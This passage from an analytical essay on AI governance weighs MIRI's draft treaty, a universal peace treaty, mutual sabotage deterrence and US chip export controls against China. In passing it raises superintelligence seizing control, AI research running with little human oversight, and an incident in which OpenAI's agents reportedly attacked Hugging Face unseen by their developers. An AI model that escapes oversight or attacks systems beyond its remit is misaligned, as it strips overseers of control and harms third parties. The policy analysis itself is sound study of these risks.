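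A government could also misuse the powers the agreement requires. A list of every important AI researcher, with their employers and the subjects they may not discuss, would be useful to a secret police force. MIRI acknowledges this danger but thinks racing carries a greater one, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. It suggests keeping the new powers narrow, making their use public and sharing control of them between countries. Those safeguards would help most in countries with independent courts and a free press. China's government could follow the agreement exactly and still use it to watch its critics.

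### Whether enforcement could start a war

MIRI responds to the charge that its treaty authorises war by arguing that states already attack projects they consider a mortal threat, regardless of treaties. It argues that clear rules would deter violators and make it harder to use superintelligence as an excuse for conquest. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, compares the coalition to alliances that former enemies formed against a shared danger.

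The comparison works only if governments agree that the danger is real. Suppose Russia stayed outside the agreement and used 50,000 smuggled chips to build a data centre for what it called weather forecasting. American and Chinese analysts might conclude that Russia was training a forbidden model. Members would have promised not to retaliate against a strike on the data centre, but Russia would not have, and it has nuclear weapons. The draft requires no stronger evidence for attacking a nuclear power than for attacking anyone else.

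The evidence might also be wrong. MIRI cites as a precedent the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. Five years later the two countries invaded Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that it turned out not to have. A hidden training run would be harder to distinguish from harmless activity than a weapons factory would. The council could review an attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

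The use of force is therefore the weakest part of the plan. A safer plan would rely on cutting off chips and require the council's approval before any attack, but it would leave the coalition few options against a determined country that already had enough chips. MIRI would probably consider that too great a risk, and anyone certain of its premise would have to agree.

### A treaty against war itself

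Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worry more about the state of the world when superintelligence arrives than about how developers build it. A country might use superintelligence to conquer others, or the superintelligence might itself fight for control. They think rivalry between countries makes both more likely, because political leaders who fear an enemy will override any safeguards engineers have built in. Like Katzke and Futerman, they also fear that a rival would attack a country before it finished building superintelligence.

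Their treaty would commit its members not to declare or fight wars against other states, including cyber wars and wars that used AI. It would come into force once 40 countries had ratified it. Members would take complaints to the United Nations, track deaths in armed conflict and teach peace in schools. An optional protocol would commit them to settle civil wars through negotiation. A companion convention would ban cyberweapons and any weapon based on superintelligence, but the proposal sets no limits on AI training. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020), an earlier version of the proposal, suggested launching the treaty alongside a breakthrough in fusion energy, much as Baruch tried to use the arrival of nuclear power in 1946.

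Carayannis and Draper argue that governments would join the treaty out of both self-interest and social pressure. They rely on a study of British and American archives by the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who found that both governments accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly because they wanted to look civilised. They also hope the treaty would influence a superintelligence, which might take it as evidence of what humanity wants and hesitate to fight even if its owners told it to.

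That last hope is hard to defend. A superintelligence would have no reason to respect a treaty unless it cared about human wishes, and if it did care, it would have plenty of other evidence that most people want peace. The argument about rivalry is better. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two equally matched teams was enough for both to take full precautions. A peace treaty would have the same effect if it made governments less afraid of each other.

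### The record of earlier promises

In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, 15 countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and more than 60 eventually joined. The pact had no inspectors and no penalties, and its members kept the right to defend themselves. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war and called it self-defence. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

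The pact did have some lasting effects. The judges at Nuremberg relied on it to convict German leaders of waging aggressive war. *The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argues that the pact also began to end the old rule that a conqueror could lawfully keep what it took. Countries have seized much less territory since 1945 than they did before the pact. Nuclear weapons, trade and American power are other plausible reasons, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of the law.

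The UN Charter of 1945 went further by forbidding states to threaten or use force against each other, except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, which can also impose sanctions. Even so, Draper counts 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people and together killed nearly 30 million. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed self-defence, called the invasion a "special military operation" and vetoed a Council resolution condemning it.

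A universal peace treaty would have the same weakness because it would also send complaints to the United Nations. It could also come into force with 40 small countries as members and none of the states that might build superintelligence. Carayannis and Draper reply that a country that broke the treaty would face worldwide condemnation, and that states seldom break the bans on chemical and biological weapons. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban on a huge scale for years, and condemnation did not make Russia leave Ukraine. A state that believed superintelligence would let it win every future war would have even less reason to worry about its reputation.

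The peace treaty would also conflict with MIRI's agreement. A country that joined both would promise never to wage war on another state while keeping the right to bomb a foreign data centre. It could call the bombing self-defence, and MIRI's draft cites the UN Charter to support that argument, but Japan also claimed self-defence when it invaded Manchuria.

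## Deterring rivals and denying them chips

MIRI's draft agreement would let its members attack a secret AI project as a last resort. Some strategists expect governments to threaten such attacks even without a treaty, and think the threat could stop anyone from racing to superintelligence. The United States is meanwhile trying to stay ahead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. A government can pursue either strategy without a shared institution or its rival's consent.

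### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other powers would therefore try to disable the project first, through anything from covert interference to an attack on a data centre. Each power would expect this and refrain from a bid for dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

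In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) treat threats of sabotage as inevitable but think governments can make them less dangerous. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke them, escalate gradually from mild interference, avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects, and add verification over time. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight.

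The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and both understand which activities would provoke an attack. The attacker also needs the means to disable a project and the will to use them. The victim has to respond with restraint, or an attack on a data centre could start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that laboratories must be secure enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them.

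The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the two work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes an attack | A nuclear strike | Progress towards superintelligence |
| What the attack destroys | Cities and armed forces | An AI project |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to strike back | Nothing, since the projects must stay exposed |
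| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their idea relies on striking first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

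The punishment is also much milder than nuclear retaliation. In the invented race between two states, a state could expect 57 if both were careful and 70 if it raced against a careful rival. If sabotage only sent the racer back to the careful contest, the racer would risk nothing by trying. If the racer also lost equipment and time, so that it could expect only 40, racing would be worse than being careful once the chance of successful sabotage exceeded 43%. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND similarly objected in 2025 that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, because the racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

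### Why a declining state might attack

War is costly, so two governments that agreed about its likely outcome could both do better by dividing what they would otherwise fight over. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to make promises that will hold later, which is known as the commitment problem. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

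Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. Today each has a 50% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. Each can therefore expect 40 from fighting, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than that. But B will soon finish a project that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave A with at most 20, so A does better by attacking now. To avoid this, B would promise A 45 permanently, because the remaining 55 is more than B can expect from a war today. But A knows that B would gain by breaking this promise once the project is finished.

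In this example, A has a reason to attack if B's chance of winning will rise by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides would lose a combined 20 in a war. If each side would lose 200, as might happen in a nuclear war, no shift in power would be large enough to give A a reason to attack. If A could stop B's project through sabotage with only small losses, a much smaller shift would give it a reason to do so. Sabotage is therefore a more believable threat than war, but also a more likely way for a war to begin.

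Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, which a state fights to avoid becoming weaker, and preemptive attacks, which it launches because it expects the other side to strike first. A treaty could remove A's motive to attack by stopping the project or giving A a share that B could not take back. Supporters of mutual sabotage hope that B will never start the project because A can always disable it.

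### Whether power would shift that far

In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, James Fearon argues that superintelligence would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed state. To avoid retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy nearly every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, or stop almost every weapon that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. North Korea is dangerous to invade despite its tiny economy, and even explosive economic growth in the United States would not change that.

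This is a good argument against fears of sudden conquest, but only if the defender has time to adapt. Fearon accepts that AI could improve a first strike's chances of success against forces that had not adapted, and that efforts to restore the balance could be dangerous. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which mutual threats between governments would not prevent.

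However, leaders act on what they believe, and they may not accept Fearon's argument. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found the risk of such an attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. Clark sees a dilemma, because officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but convincing them of its power may make them more willing to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but companies looking for investors have an incentive to oversell it.

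China may not want to attack an American project even if it expects the project to succeed. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and try to apply them better. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If so, the stand-off that Hendrycks and his co-authors thought was already forming has not yet appeared.

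### The dispute over sabotage

Governments may not see enough of their rivals' AI development for the threat to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less equipment than its American competitors. A government could also mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence. A government that watched 50 large projects a year and misjudged 2% of the harmless ones would have about one false alarm a year. Even developers can't always see what their own systems are doing, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

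Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposals, and that openness would reduce the danger. Governments would indeed fear each other's projects anyway, but a government that has prepared sabotage and announced when it will use it has less time to doubt a warning. Spying also makes openness harder, because an agent who checks a laboratory's progress may steal its findings.

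The two sides disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the leading projects are vulnerable because they depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. Both may be right, because an attacker could set back one project without disabling a whole industry. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, also criticises the idea. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

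Automated research is also an unclear red line, because AI takes over a laboratory's work gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful, and note that no one has tested which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response. But a country gains little by approaching that threshold, whereas an AI developer gains from every further step of automation. Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, says the final leap could take days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years.

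Better security would make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI*, which considers deterrence promising, warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Yet the EU already requires developers to protect their most powerful models from theft, and few governments would want to leave their own laboratories open to foreign spies. Mazarr and colleagues feared that the two powers would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

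Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and above all make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. This advice suits a world in which AI improves through many small steps, as Mazarr expects. It would help little against a sudden leap, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when a leap seemed near.

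### What American chip controls cover

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping advanced chips away from dangerous actors. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, for military and commercial reasons. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 suppliers needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from data centres abroad.

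The US Commerce Department tried to close that gap on 16 November with a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers access through intermediaries and counts linked data centres as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

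At the speed assumed in the earlier inspection example, 750 chips would need about 39 days to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing for research and small models, but not enough to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for approved buyers. Compliance depends mainly on suppliers checking their customers. If a data centre refuses to name its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced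 AI Chips* (2026). Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

| What a Chinese company wants | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips | The United States bars their export to China |
| Nvidia's H200 | Approved buyers may import it under American rules, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it and Beijing restricts imports |
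| Large amounts of rented computing abroad | The supplier or data centre needs an American licence |
| Chinese-made chips | Legal, and Beijing encourages it |

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued the conditions in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that ten companies could each buy up to 75,000 chips. Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, partly because they worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

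Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same assumed speed, those chips together could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about five days.

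### The effect on China

China has far less computing power than the United States, and domestic production has not made up the difference. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described Huawei's chips in December 2025 as slower than Nvidia's but increasingly good enough for Chinese companies and government bodies. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that overseas computing had become important.

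Smuggling has weakened the controls. American researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China the year before, though the number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. A recent study described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns alone can't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

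A country can be far behind in total computing and still train a model close to the frontier. At the speed in the inspection example, 140,000 chips would take three weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. A chip shortage does more to limit how many experiments a country can run and how many people and companies can use its models. This may explain why China's models were still only months behind in quality in 2025 despite three years of controls, though nobody knows how close they would have been without the controls.

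The controls apply to chips regardless of the buyer's purpose, so they restrict both civilian and military AI. They affect frontier models most. An army needs few advanced chips to run targeting software and can use much simpler ones in its drones, so the controls would not keep China from building autonomous weapons or connecting AI to its early-warning systems.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

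Supporters argue that a large American lead would give developers time to test their systems. A developer that is far ahead has less reason to skimp on safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chip controls could provide that lead without China's agreement or any inspectors.

A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Trump says the United States is at least a year ahead and will not slow down, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause. American companies also compete with one another, and holding China back does not relieve that pressure. Without a rule such as Amodei's compulsory wait, chip controls are more likely to preserve an American advantage than to provide more time for safety work.

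Chip controls also affect China's expectations. In the example of states A and B, A attacks because it expects to be weaker tomorrow, and controls meant to keep China behind give China a reason to expect the same. Mueller recalls that strategic desperation drove Japan to attack the United States in 1941. An American oil embargo had helped create that desperation. China is not in that position, since it can make some of its own chips and seems to expect a long competition. But the danger would grow if its leaders came to think that superintelligence was near and that they could not build it.

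Taiwan makes this more serious because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war that destroyed the factories would hurt China badly as long as Chinese companies can buy those chips, but it would hurt less if they could buy fewer. China's leaders have many other reasons to avoid such a war, so this effect is probably small, but it works against the purpose of the controls.

Denying China chips also speeds up its efforts to make its own. Officials in Washington seem to have approved the H200 partly to slow those efforts while keeping better chips out of reach, Tom's Hardware reported. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, also urged the United States to spread its technology abroad as well as protect its lead, though it was considering the world market, not just China. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests it now values independence more than quick access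 to a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### From pressure to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a natural route to a treaty. Governments have little reason to accept inspections while they can race freely, but they might prefer them to constant sabotage. The Cold War offers some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after each had become able to destroy the other.

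Carrying out a threat to sabotage an AI project could drive the work into hiding, much as inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them. The threat is more likely to produce an agreement if neither side carries it out and both explain their fears in the dialogue that Trump and Xi have set up.

Chips are a better basis for bargaining because the United States can supply them as well as withhold them. It could license a fixed number each year in return for the right to count them and check where they are, which a treaty's chip register would also require. The conditions on H200 sales already included testing and checks on buyers, but the United States asked for a tariff rather than any limit on what China trained. China would probably want a neutral laboratory to do the testing, because it is suspicious of chips that Americans have handled.

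The American offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. Losing access to Nvidia's products doesn't hurt a country that no longer buys them, and a register of American chips would not include the chips that country makes itself. The November rule could have a similar effect sooner. Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia left records with foreign suppliers, and if they move that work to Huawei chips at home, the United States will find it harder to track.

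The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence research group, doubts that China would bargain in good faith, arguing that China is behind in chips and leading models and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. This is a reason to insist on verification and to release chips in stages, so that China would lose later deliveries if it cheated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could make it worthwhile for rivals to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI. The United States and China could start with AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, since neither gains if such AI spreads.
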